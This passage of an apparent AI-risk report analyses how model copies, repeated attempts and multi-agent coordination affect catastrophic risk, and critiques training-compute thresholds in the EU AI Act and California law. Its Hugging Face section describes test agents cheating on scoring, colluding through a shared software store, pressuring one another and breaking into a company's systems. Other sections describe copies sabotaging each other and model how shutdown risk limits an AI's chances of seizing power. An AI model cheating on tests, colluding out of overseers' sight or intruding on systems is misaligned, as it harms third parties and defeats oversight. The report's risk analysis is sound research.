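However, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight models and 13 fine-tuning data sets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. This bears on another of Shah's objections, that even if all systems were misaligned, they might have different goals. Systems with different goals would have less reason to wait for one another, and more reason to act early or expose each other.

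These experiments used fine-tuning that was known to cause misalignment. Ordinary commercial fine-tuning is probably milder, so we can't infer from the results how often it would make an aligned system misaligned.

### Similar mistakes at different companies

As with copies of one model, similarity between companies can lower the chance that at least one of them produces a dangerous system, but it also makes it more likely that all their safeguards fail together.

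There is good evidence that models from different companies make similar mistakes, at least on exam questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

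Accuracy can make models look alike for a trivial reason, because two models that are usually right will usually agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with the formula

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90 percent of four-option questions would agree on 81.3 percent of the questions if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 90 percent, their similarity is about 0.46. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are in each option. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models, comparing each only with models from other developers, and found that similarity rose with capability.

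Some of this trend could come from mistakes in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, two capable models that both give the right answer will be marked wrong in the same way. But models also make similar errors in forecasting, where actual events determine the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three forecasts reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

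Majority votes have the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

We can't estimate s from any of these figures, because a model can misunderstand a law without having hostile aims. The figures matter more for plans to have one company's model supervise another's. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes, even after allowing for accuracy. A supervisor from a different company therefore gives less protection than it seems to.

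Developers may also share weaknesses in how they align their models. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The techniques included training on human ratings, having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and changing a model's internal representations. The conditions included a sudden jump in capability and developers' unwillingness to accept worse performance for safety. Dung and Mai tentatively concluded that many of the conditions would affect several techniques at once, though the techniques also differed noticeably. Their analysis was theoretical and does not measure how likely the techniques are to fail together.

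Dung and Mai recommend prioritizing techniques that fail under different conditions, even if some are less reliable on their own, because a shared weakness can undo the benefit of having several safeguards.

### How many runs there will be

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) in training, and two had used more than 10^26. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how these numbers would grow by the end of 2028. They projected the total computing power available for AI, then divided it between large and small models in the same proportions as in past years.

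| Models counted | Median forecast | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, by end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, by end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, each year | 14–16 | 6–35 |

The number of models above a fixed level rises steeply, while the number near the frontier stays about the same each year. Comparable counts for late 2026 are hard to find, so the forecast is largely unchecked. It probably undercounts training runs, because it covers only released models and relies on a database of notable ones. But several models can come from one pre-training run, and Chang and colleagues' results suggest that such models are hardly separate draws.

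If each model counts as a separate run, growth in the number of models could raise the risk substantially. With a shared risk (s) of 4 percent and an independent risk (r) of 1.04 percent per run, the total risk is 6 percent for two models above 10^26 FLOP and 59 percent for 81. If the whole 5 percent risk of the first run were shared, the total would still be 5 percent with 81 models.

But a model that would have been at the frontier in 2025 may be less dangerous in 2028. Kumar and Manning note that training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate the largest run would be roughly 60 to 125 times larger after three years. A misaligned model that far behind might be unable to take over because stronger aligned systems would oppose it, as Hubinger argues about reckless latecomers. In that case, only the 14 to 16 models a year near the frontier would count as serious draws.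 The argument is weaker for weapons, because a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus can still do so after better models exist, unless people have used the better models to build defences.

### Independent people with dangerous tools

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modelled a world where many people can each end civilisation. E is the number of people or groups with the means to do it, and P is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the probability that civilisation survives for y years is

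(1 − P)^(E·y)

The median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. If a million people each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using such a weapon, the median is about 700 years. Sotos took this possibility seriously because biotechnology is spreading. More than 1.5 million people had written papers on genetic techniques in eight years, nearly 180,000 of them at least five. Most could not make such a weapon, but a new technique might quickly enable many of them to do so.

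This is a purely count-indexed model. With P fixed, doubling the number of people halves the median survival time, even if the technology never improves. Growth in their number shortens it further. If E grows at a continuous rate g, the world accumulates as much exposure in

ln(1 + g·y) / g

years as it would have in y years without growth. For a median of 600 years and growth of 1 percent a year, this is ln(7)/0.01, or about 190 years. Growth of 10 percent reduces it to 41 years, and if the number of people doubled every year, it would be less than nine.

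Sotos suggests that machine intelligences could also count towards E if they had the means to end civilisation. But counting a million copies of one misaligned model separately would be a mistake, because the formula requires independent decisions. People who might misuse a weapon have different motives and circumstances, so the fact that one is harmless is little evidence about the rest, whereas if one copy of a model is harmless, the others probably are too.

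The difference also affects how to treat uncertainty about P. Sotos says that letting P vary around its average would lower the chance of survival. This is true if different people have different known values of P, because one person who is certain to attack is enough to end civilisation. But if everyone shares one unknown P, uncertainty raises the chance of survival, as it did for SketchyBot. Misalignment shared by similar models is more like this second case.

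Misuse also has shared causes, since a model that will help one person build a weapon will probably help many others. Releasing it could raise E for everyone at once, even though each person still decides separately whether to attack. People who want such help can also look for the least careful developer. An attacker needs only one model that is capable of helping and poorly protected, so the safety of the first model does little to rule out this danger. If each new model has an independent 5 percent chance of meeting both conditions, the chance that at least one such model is available is 54 percent with 15 models and 98 percent with 81.

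## When many copies add up to greater capability

So far, this report has treated each extra copy of a model only as another chance for something to go wrong. Copies with the same weights tend to succeed or fail together, so the thousandth seemed to add little risk. But a thousand copies working on one problem may be able to do things that a single copy can't, in which case their number matters even if they are identical. They could all attempt the same task, so that only one has to succeed. They could also divide a large task, or act together so that each copy's actions make the others more effective.

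### Many attempts at one problem

The formula for the risk from independent trials works equally well for successes. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers call the average of this over a set of problems "coverage", or pass@k.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that a model can solve many more problems when given repeated attempts. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent of the software faults in a standard test with one attempt at each, and 56 percent with 250 attempts at each. The best system at the time fixed 43 percent with one attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price.

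These models are long out of date, but the experiments suggest that more attempts can make up for lower capability at a roughly predictable rate. When Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts, models from the same family had curves of similar shape, with the weaker models' curves further to the right. Because a shift on a logarithmic scale corresponds to multiplication, a weaker model needed roughly a fixed multiple of the stronger model's attempts to reach the same coverage on a given kind of task.

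More attempts do not always make up for lower capability. Pythia, a family of eight small models, solved none of the programming contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. The same number of attempts raised one Pythia model's score on mathematics problems from 0.27 to 57 percent. Repetition greatly amplified a weak ability in mathematics but produced no measurable ability in contest programming.

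Letting one copy work for longer also helps some models more than others. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed ten models on 71 long research and engineering tasks. The average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 between the early and late stages, but the share of models still improving on a task fell from 83 to 48 percent. In formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started with similar scores, which later diverged.

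### Where coverage levels off

For any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. If p is one half, ten attempts all fail only one time in 1,024. Average coverage over many problems usually approaches 100 percent far more slowly, following a power law:

−ln(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained the difference. Problems vary in difficulty, and after many attempts nearly all the remaining failures come from the few problems with a tiny chance p of being solved on each attempt. The average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). For example, if p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, then b is 1 and the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or one in 11 after ten attempts.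 Averaging over different values of p slowed the growth of SketchyBot's risk in the same way.

The explanation also accounts for an exception. When researchers repeatedly tried to get harmful answers from Llama 3 8B, they eventually succeeded with every prompt. Because no very resistant prompts were left to slow the decline, the failure rate fell faster than a power law.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that coverage levels off at the share of problems that the model has a nonzero chance of solving on a single attempt. This ceiling depends on the model, not the number of attempts. In practice, it is hard to tell a zero chance from a very small one. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some probability would solve every problem given unlimited attempts. But *MOOSE-Star* (2026) reports that brute-force sampling levelled off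 on scientific discovery tasks because many had almost no chance of being solved in any practical number of attempts.

A test with few attempts per problem can't locate the ceiling on coverage, however many problems it includes, according to *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026). Suppose a model attempts each problem once and solves half of them. It might have an even chance on every problem, so that coverage would approach 100 percent with more attempts, or it might always solve one half and never the other, so that coverage would stay at 50 percent. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tests forecasts for up to 10,000 attempts and notes that the leading developers need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts.

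The ranking of two models can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) measures success at both one attempt and 256, because training that rewards correct answers can raise the first while lowering the second. Suppose model A always solves 60 percent of problems and never solves the rest, while model B has a 10 percent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. A is far ahead on one attempt, but with 50 attempts B reaches 99.5 percent while A stays at 60. Deciding which model is at the capability frontier therefore requires choosing how many attempts to allow.

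### When failures are free

One success among thousands of failures is useful only if someone can recognise it. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. When they had to pick one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers, accuracy improved at best from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. Bay and Yearick explain that a vote settles on the model's most common answer within a few dozen attempts. If the right answer comes up 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent, a large vote will almost never pick the right answer, even though a single attempt would be right 30 percent of the time.

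Some dangerous tasks come with their own check. An attacker who wants to break into a program can test each attempt on a private copy, where it either works or doesn't. Seizing power offers no such rehearsal, and a failed attempt may alert people who then prevent the next one. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt leads to a shutdown. The chance of ever succeeding is then

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

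however many attempts the system would like to make. With p at one in 1,000 and no risk of shutdown, 10,000 attempts are almost certain to include a success. If each failure carries a 1 percent risk of shutdown, the chance of success never exceeds about 9 percent, and at 10 percent it never exceeds 1 percent. Number can therefore replace capability fairly well in work that an AI system can do in private and check for itself, and rather badly where failures are visible.

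### Dividing the work

A group can also split a task into parts. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adapts Amdahl's law, a standard formula from computer engineering, to estimate how much faster N agents would finish than one:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − F) + F/(N × E))

F is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel, and E is the efficiency of their coordination. If both are 0.8, values the paper offers only as an illustration, four agents are 2.2 times as fast as one and 16 agents are 3.8 times as fast. Adding agents could never make the work more than five times as fast, because a fifth of it has to happen in sequence.

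If one copy could finish a job given more time, the speed gained by running many copies counts as a new ability only when there is a deadline. For example, a group that finds and exploits a flaw in two days can succeed before the flaw is repaired, while a single agent that needs ten days would be too late.

The formula assumes that coordination is about equally efficient at any group size, but experiments suggest otherwise. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had between one and eight copies of a model discuss exam questions. Small models did worse as the group grew. Larger models often improved at first and then declined, and Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy in logical reasoning fell by 27 percentage points between one agent and eight. To check that longer conversations were not the cause, the researchers padded all of them to the same length.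 Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy in abstract algebra still rose from 61 percent with two agents to 73 percent with four, then fell to 65 percent with eight. But they used only 17 questions per subject and asked each three times, so the rise was six more right answers and the fall was four fewer.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations. The table gives the change in average score relative to one agent for five of its six tests.

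| Task | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Software repair | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis splits easily into separate lines of research, but in the planning task each step depends on the one before. Groups of agents spent much of their effort on that task sending messages about work that one agent could do in three moves. Groups tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where that agent succeeded more than 45 percent of the time alone.

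These results are weaker evidence about the effect of extra copies than they seem. Kim and colleagues gave every group the same total computation as the single agent, so they measured the effect of dividing a fixed amount of computation. A developer who buys more chips can add copies without taking computation from the existing ones. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) reports an experiment closer to that situation, using a system that helps agents keep track of changes to shared code. As the limit on agents rose from two to eight, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores rose steadily, and each additional percentage point cost about the same.

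How a group shares information may also determine whether it outperforms independent attempts. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system in which agents split the job of writing provably correct programs into smaller goals. Putting more computation into one such system worked better than starting a second independent copy, up to about 1,200 model calls. For a single agent working through the steps in order, starting a second copy became the better use of computation after about 22 calls.

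*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports another weakness of groups of identical agents. The gain from each additional agent soon fell almost to zero, and two different agents did as well as 16 identical ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives some idea of why. When 30 copies of a model started on the same project at once, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents sharing a computer system sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117.

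Anthropic also had 45 agents search for software vulnerabilities while sharing tools and findings, and compared them with agents that worked separately. The coordinated agents found 266 vulnerabilities and the separate ones found 21, but the coordinated agents used about four times as much computation and searched more of the code. In the parts that both groups searched, cooperation had little measurable effect on the number found for the same amount of computation. The two groups found mostly different vulnerabilities.

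Coordination may become easier as models improve. In Anthropic's tests with groups of 10 to 80 agents building a computer game, larger groups of older models completed a much smaller share of the changes they proposed to the shared code. Several newer models avoided this problem by rarely editing each other's files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared code and completed most of its changes, though every group's game was bad. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that groups have so far depended largely on clever instructions, and that developers will increasingly train models to cooperate. If so, an additional copy will become more useful as models become more capable, and experiments on older models will underestimate how useful.

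### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and some began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of one another in a software store they all used and started leaving messages there. Within a week, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

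This account comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates advanced AI models, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

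METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably would not have. The best evidence comes from experiments in which an agent risked failing its own task, or ended its own run, to get information for the others. A lone agent can't learn from an experiment that shuts it down, however much time it has. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to take the risk.

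Other parts of the incident depended more on what individual agents could do. One agent found working login credentials and later the first way into Hugging Face's systems, and another gained much deeper access. Hundreds of agents joined only after the first had shown that an attack was possible. Having more agents made it more likely that at least one would make such a discovery, but each discovery still required a model able to make it.

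METR also says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents never found the general method of fooling the test that they were looking for, but they didn't need one. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers, and METR believes OpenAI's scoring would have accepted them. Hundreds of agents still spent days trying to get around a second check that OpenAI had never put in place. They were convinced it would catch them, and because they were nearly identical, none of them questioned that assumption.

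We can't determine from this incident how much of the outcome was due to the number of agents and how much to their capability. Separating the two would require running the same test with 12 agents, with 120, with a single agent given the whole group's computation, and with 1,200 copies of a weaker model. METR could not run these comparisons because OpenAI had withdrawn the internal research model that made up about 95 percent of the agents involved.

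The agents did not act independently, since more than 90 percent of the 533 already active on the message board when the attack began soon took part. Shared weights made SketchyBot's risk grow more slowly than the number of copies, but communication can make risk grow faster. Suppose each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a hidden channel, and once one finds it, all the others join in. With 100 agents, there is a 1 percent chance that any of them finds it, so on average one agent takes part. With 10,000 agents, the chance is 63 percent and the average is about 6,300. A hundredfold increase in agents therefore multiplies the expected number of participants by more than 6,000. The real case was less extreme, since most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the board.

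But copies don't always help each other. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and didn't tell them about one another. With every model tested, the copies began to sabotage one another, though 98 percent of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The agents in the OpenAI test had similar tasks and could all use the same trick, so they had a reason to cooperate that Anthropic's three copies lacked.

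### What counts as one system

Whether these effects come from number or from capability depends on what "capability" describes. Kim and colleagues define an agent system as a set of agents together with their shared environment, the channels between them and the rules that direct their work. Adding or connecting agents changes such a system and may make it more capable, even though the model is the same. If "capability" instead describes a single model, it has not increased, and the whole change comes from the number of copies.

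People can get the right total risk either by counting agents or by treating a team of them as one more capable system, if they do so consistently. Suppose 100 agents work on a project, and each would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe alone, but together they have a one-in-1,000 chance. Multiplying the risk of an agent working alone by 100 gives one in 10,000, which misses nine tenths of the danger. Treating the team as one trial of a more capable system gives the right answer. But multiplying the team's risk by 100 counts the number of agents twice and gives 10 percent.

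Whether capability is measured by the model or by the whole system also affects which view of risk seems right. Suppose a developer stops training new models but learns to connect its existing ones in teams of 1,000 instead of ten, and the risk rises. If we measure by the model, capability hasn't changed, so the rise looks like evidence that risk depends on number. But the larger teams are more capable than any earlier system, so the same rise fits the view that risk depends on capability if we measure the whole system. Switching from the first measure to the second moves the added hazard from N·p(c) to s(c) in the sum from the start of the report and leaves H unchanged. People who disagree about whether "capability" or "number" drives the risk can therefore be disagreeing partly about definitions.

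A natural rule would treat copies as one system if they can exchange information and are working towards the same result, which is close to how Carlsmith decides what counts as one agent. But nobody may know in advance which copies will meet these conditions. For example, OpenAI had planned for tens of thousands of separate agents, but within four days of the first message on the main board, about 700 of them had worked on a single attack. Nearly all of those 700 were copies of one model that OpenAI had meant to test one at a time.

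## Training compute as a stand-in for danger

Capability is hard to measure when it depends on how many copies and attempts we count. Lawmakers need a simpler measure that they can apply before a system exists. Several have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). A thousand of Nvidia's older A100 chips would need about a year at full speed to perform 10^25 operations.

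### From operations to danger

Heim and Koessler (2024) set out the reasoning behind such rules in *Training Compute Thresholds*. More training compute lowers a model's loss (its average prediction error) by an amount researchers can predict from "scaling laws" fitted to earlier models. A lower loss usually brings greater capability, which usually brings greater risk because people can misuse the model for more dangerous purposes and will rely on it in more important settings.

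Each of these links is only approximate. Scaling laws describe past models and might not hold for new ways of training. Some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly while the loss fell smoothly, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with accidents. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

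Some invented figures show how the link between compute and risk weakens over several steps. In a simple chain, where each quantity depends only on the one before it, the correlations multiply. With correlations of 0.95 between compute and loss, 0.8 between loss and capability, and 0.5 between capability and risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.38. Differences in compute would then account for only 14 percent of the variation in risk.

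In the sum from the start of the report, a threshold on a single training run stands in for c, the capability of a model, but does not account for N, the number of trials. Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and runs 10,000 tasks a day on it, while another trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and runs a billion tasks a day. The EU's presumption covers only the first model. If the hazard per task is one in 100 billion for the first model and one in a trillion for the second, the risk over a year is about 0.004 percent for the first and 31 percent for the second.

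The threshold also leaves out the number of training runs. A company could train ten models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each without crossing it, even though each run might add to the chance of producing a dangerous model.

Heim and Koessler suggest that training compute indirectly tracks how much a model is used, since more capable models attract more users. That is plausible, but smaller models generally need less computation per answer, so the same chips can run more copies of them. The most heavily used model may therefore not be the one that took the most compute to train.

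### A first filter

Compute has practical advantages over better measures of danger. A developer can estimate it before training starts from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, which matters if a regulator wants the developer to protect the weights from theft during training. A company that rents out chips can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Compute is also fairly hard to manipulate. A developer could make a model do badly on a test without reducing its abilities, but using less compute with the same training method produces a weaker model.

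A compute threshold also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26.

Capability tests, by contrast, require a model to test, and nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release. A rule that depends on user numbers can't govern how a developer handles the training data, because training ends before anyone knows whether the rule applies.

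Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should be used only to select models for closer scrutiny, and that capability tests should then determine most of the safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that a crude threshold does little harm if developers who cross it only have to register with the government, because the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork.

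This is a good defence against the complaint that the filter catches harmless models, but it doesn't address the dangerous models that the filter misses. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious mistake for a first filter, because a model below the threshold may not get the second look that models above it will.

### Objections to the number and to the measure

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) points out that none of the policies with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP justified choosing that number over a larger or smaller one. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, occur in models trained with far less compute than either threshold. Hooker also argues that small models increasingly beat large ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 percent as many parameters (the adjustable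 numbers inside a model).

The comparison of parameters is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one. Heim and Koessler also reply that Hooker misrepresents the rules, which mostly require developers to report and test their models. But they agree that nobody knows how much risk to expect at a given level of compute, so they have no real answer to the complaint that the numbers are arbitrary.

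A different objection applies even if the number is right. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, say compute is a limited predictor of risk because it leaves out how models are distributed and adopted in the economy. California's governor had requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. It describes four kinds of threshold:

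| Threshold based on | Example | What it mainly tracks |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Ability to bear the cost of regulation |
| The cost of development | Training compute | Capability, indirectly |
| The model | Results of tests for hacking ability | Capability |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Reach |

The report recommends choosing the measure that fits the purpose of the rule. If lawmakers want to prevent misuse of a particular ability, they should test for it. If they are worried about large-scale harm from widespread adoption, they should measure impact. Bommasani and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, if at all, and never alone.

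User numbers are also flawed as a measure because they can be hard to count. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run them, and the developer may not know how many people do. Regulators would then need another way to monitor the market.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms and data allow developers to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes

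1 / log₁₀ r years

If the compute a model requires falls threefold each year, it falls tenfold in 1/0.477 years, or about 2.1 years. A model that once required 10^26 FLOP, enough to reach California's threshold, would then require 10^25.

Estimates of r differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. It found reductions of between twofold and 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year, but called this method quite unreliable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho also gives a best guess of tenfold a year, but his estimate includes the later stages of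 training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its higher figure by weighting some capability levels more than others.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1 year |
| Epoch AI, 80 percent range | 2-fold to 50-fold | 3.3 years to 7 months |
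| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months |

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a model trained in December 2026 with just under 10^25 FLOP would match one that needed about 1.3 × 10^26 when the Act began. If it falls tenfold a year, the model would match one that needed about 2 × 10^27, far more than any training run of 2024 used. So if Ho's guess is right, models below the same legal threshold can now be much more capable than any its drafters could have tested.

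The drift may be slower than this. Researchers often estimate it by drawing a line through a handful of models, and Ho says that relaxing one assumption in his earlier work could make the rate up to nine times slower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises the more basic problem that some improvements help large models much more than small ones. In its experiments, a modern Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from developers training larger models, where the newer design has a greater advantage.

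If so, a model that stays just below 10^25 FLOP won't gain as much each year as the estimates suggest. However, the paper extrapolates from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to models of 10^23 FLOP. Ho also points out that capability rose in the year before his article without much growth in training compute, which he attributes mainly to better data. Better data can help a model of any size, so at least some of the drift probably applies to a fixed threshold.

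*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* cites estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, only about three times as much. The GPT-5 estimate is above the EU's threshold but below California's. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model.

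### Should the threshold go up or down?

If a certain level of capability is dangerous in itself, such as the ability to help a novice make a virus, the compute threshold has to fall as efficiency improves. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes this argument and warns that small clusters of chips that nobody monitors could eventually provide enough compute for a catastrophically dangerous model. If the danger instead comes from whichever models are most advanced, the threshold has to rise as the largest training runs grow. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

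These two rules soon diverge. If both thresholds start at 10^25 FLOP and efficiency improves tenfold each year, the first would have to fall to 10^23 after two years. Over the same period, the second would rise to 2.5 × 10^26, 2,500 times the first.

Hooker proposes a threshold of the second kind, which would adjust automatically to cover a fixed percentile of each year's models, alongside an index that combines several measures of risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also defines the frontier relative to other models, but by performance, and includes any system no more than a year behind the best. Such definitions suit the view that stronger aligned systems can contain a weaker misaligned one. They are much less suitable for weapons risks, because a model could drop out of scope after a year and still be able to help someone build a weapon.

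Heim and Koessler give other reasons for raising a threshold. Regulators may learn that models they had worried about are harmless, or society may get better at defending itself. As computing prices fall, a fixed threshold also covers more small developers, although this doesn't make any individual model safer. The AI Act sets a fixed threshold and requires the European Commission to amend it as technology changes. Heim and Koessler note that lawmakers could instead tie a threshold to the largest training run so far, so that it moves automatically, but they think regulators should still be able to adjust it.

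### Compute spent after training

A developer can also improve a model's results by spending more computation on each answer, for example by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. This is inference compute, and it doesn't count towards a threshold on training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

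A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute (four orders of magnitude more) would therefore perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or about 6 × 10^26, FLOP. Its training compute would be well below both legal thresholds, but it would perform like a model above them.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, give similar figures. They estimate that increasing inference by a factor of 100 to 1,000 usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. In mathematics and coding, a further increase in inference can reduce it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. But many methods stop helping after a certain amount of inference, and, like the repeated attempts in the previous section, they work best on problems where someone can check the answer.

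More inference per task also means fewer tasks on the same chips. Ord points out that if a new model needs 100 times as much inference, its developer can initially use it for only one percent as many tasks. The effect on total hazard, N·p, depends on how steeply the hazard per task rises with capability. If a company gives each task ten times the inference, Ord's rule implies that its model performs as if it had been trained with about five times the compute, but the company can run only a tenth as many tasks. N·p then rises if the hazard per task grows more than 27-fold for every tenfold increase in training compute, and falls if it grows more slowly.

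Regulators could try to add inference compute to the threshold, but Ord thinks the rule would then have to regulate dangerous uses rather than dangerous objects, as a training threshold does. The same model weights could be below the threshold when used on a simple question and above it when someone spends thousands of dollars on a hard one.

Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", causes a related problem. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with three percent of the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for up to a tenfold reduction in training compute when they assess such models. Under their proposal, a student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could count as 2 × 10^25 and come under the EU's presumption.

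A regulator may already know about the teacher model, which makes a distilled student less worrying than an unknown new model with the same abilities. But the student needs less compute to run, so people may run far more copies of it. Multiplying the compute savings from distillation by the yearly fall in compute needed to reach a given level of ability could count some savings twice, because some estimates of that fall already include distilled models.

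### What the laws count

*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing rules that use training-compute thresholds and found that none attaches obligations to inference. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also required companies to report computing clusters above a certain speed. Heim and Koessler note that such clusters can run models as well as train them. This requirement therefore came closer to tracking the number of copies, though it measured how many a company could run rather than how many it actually ran.

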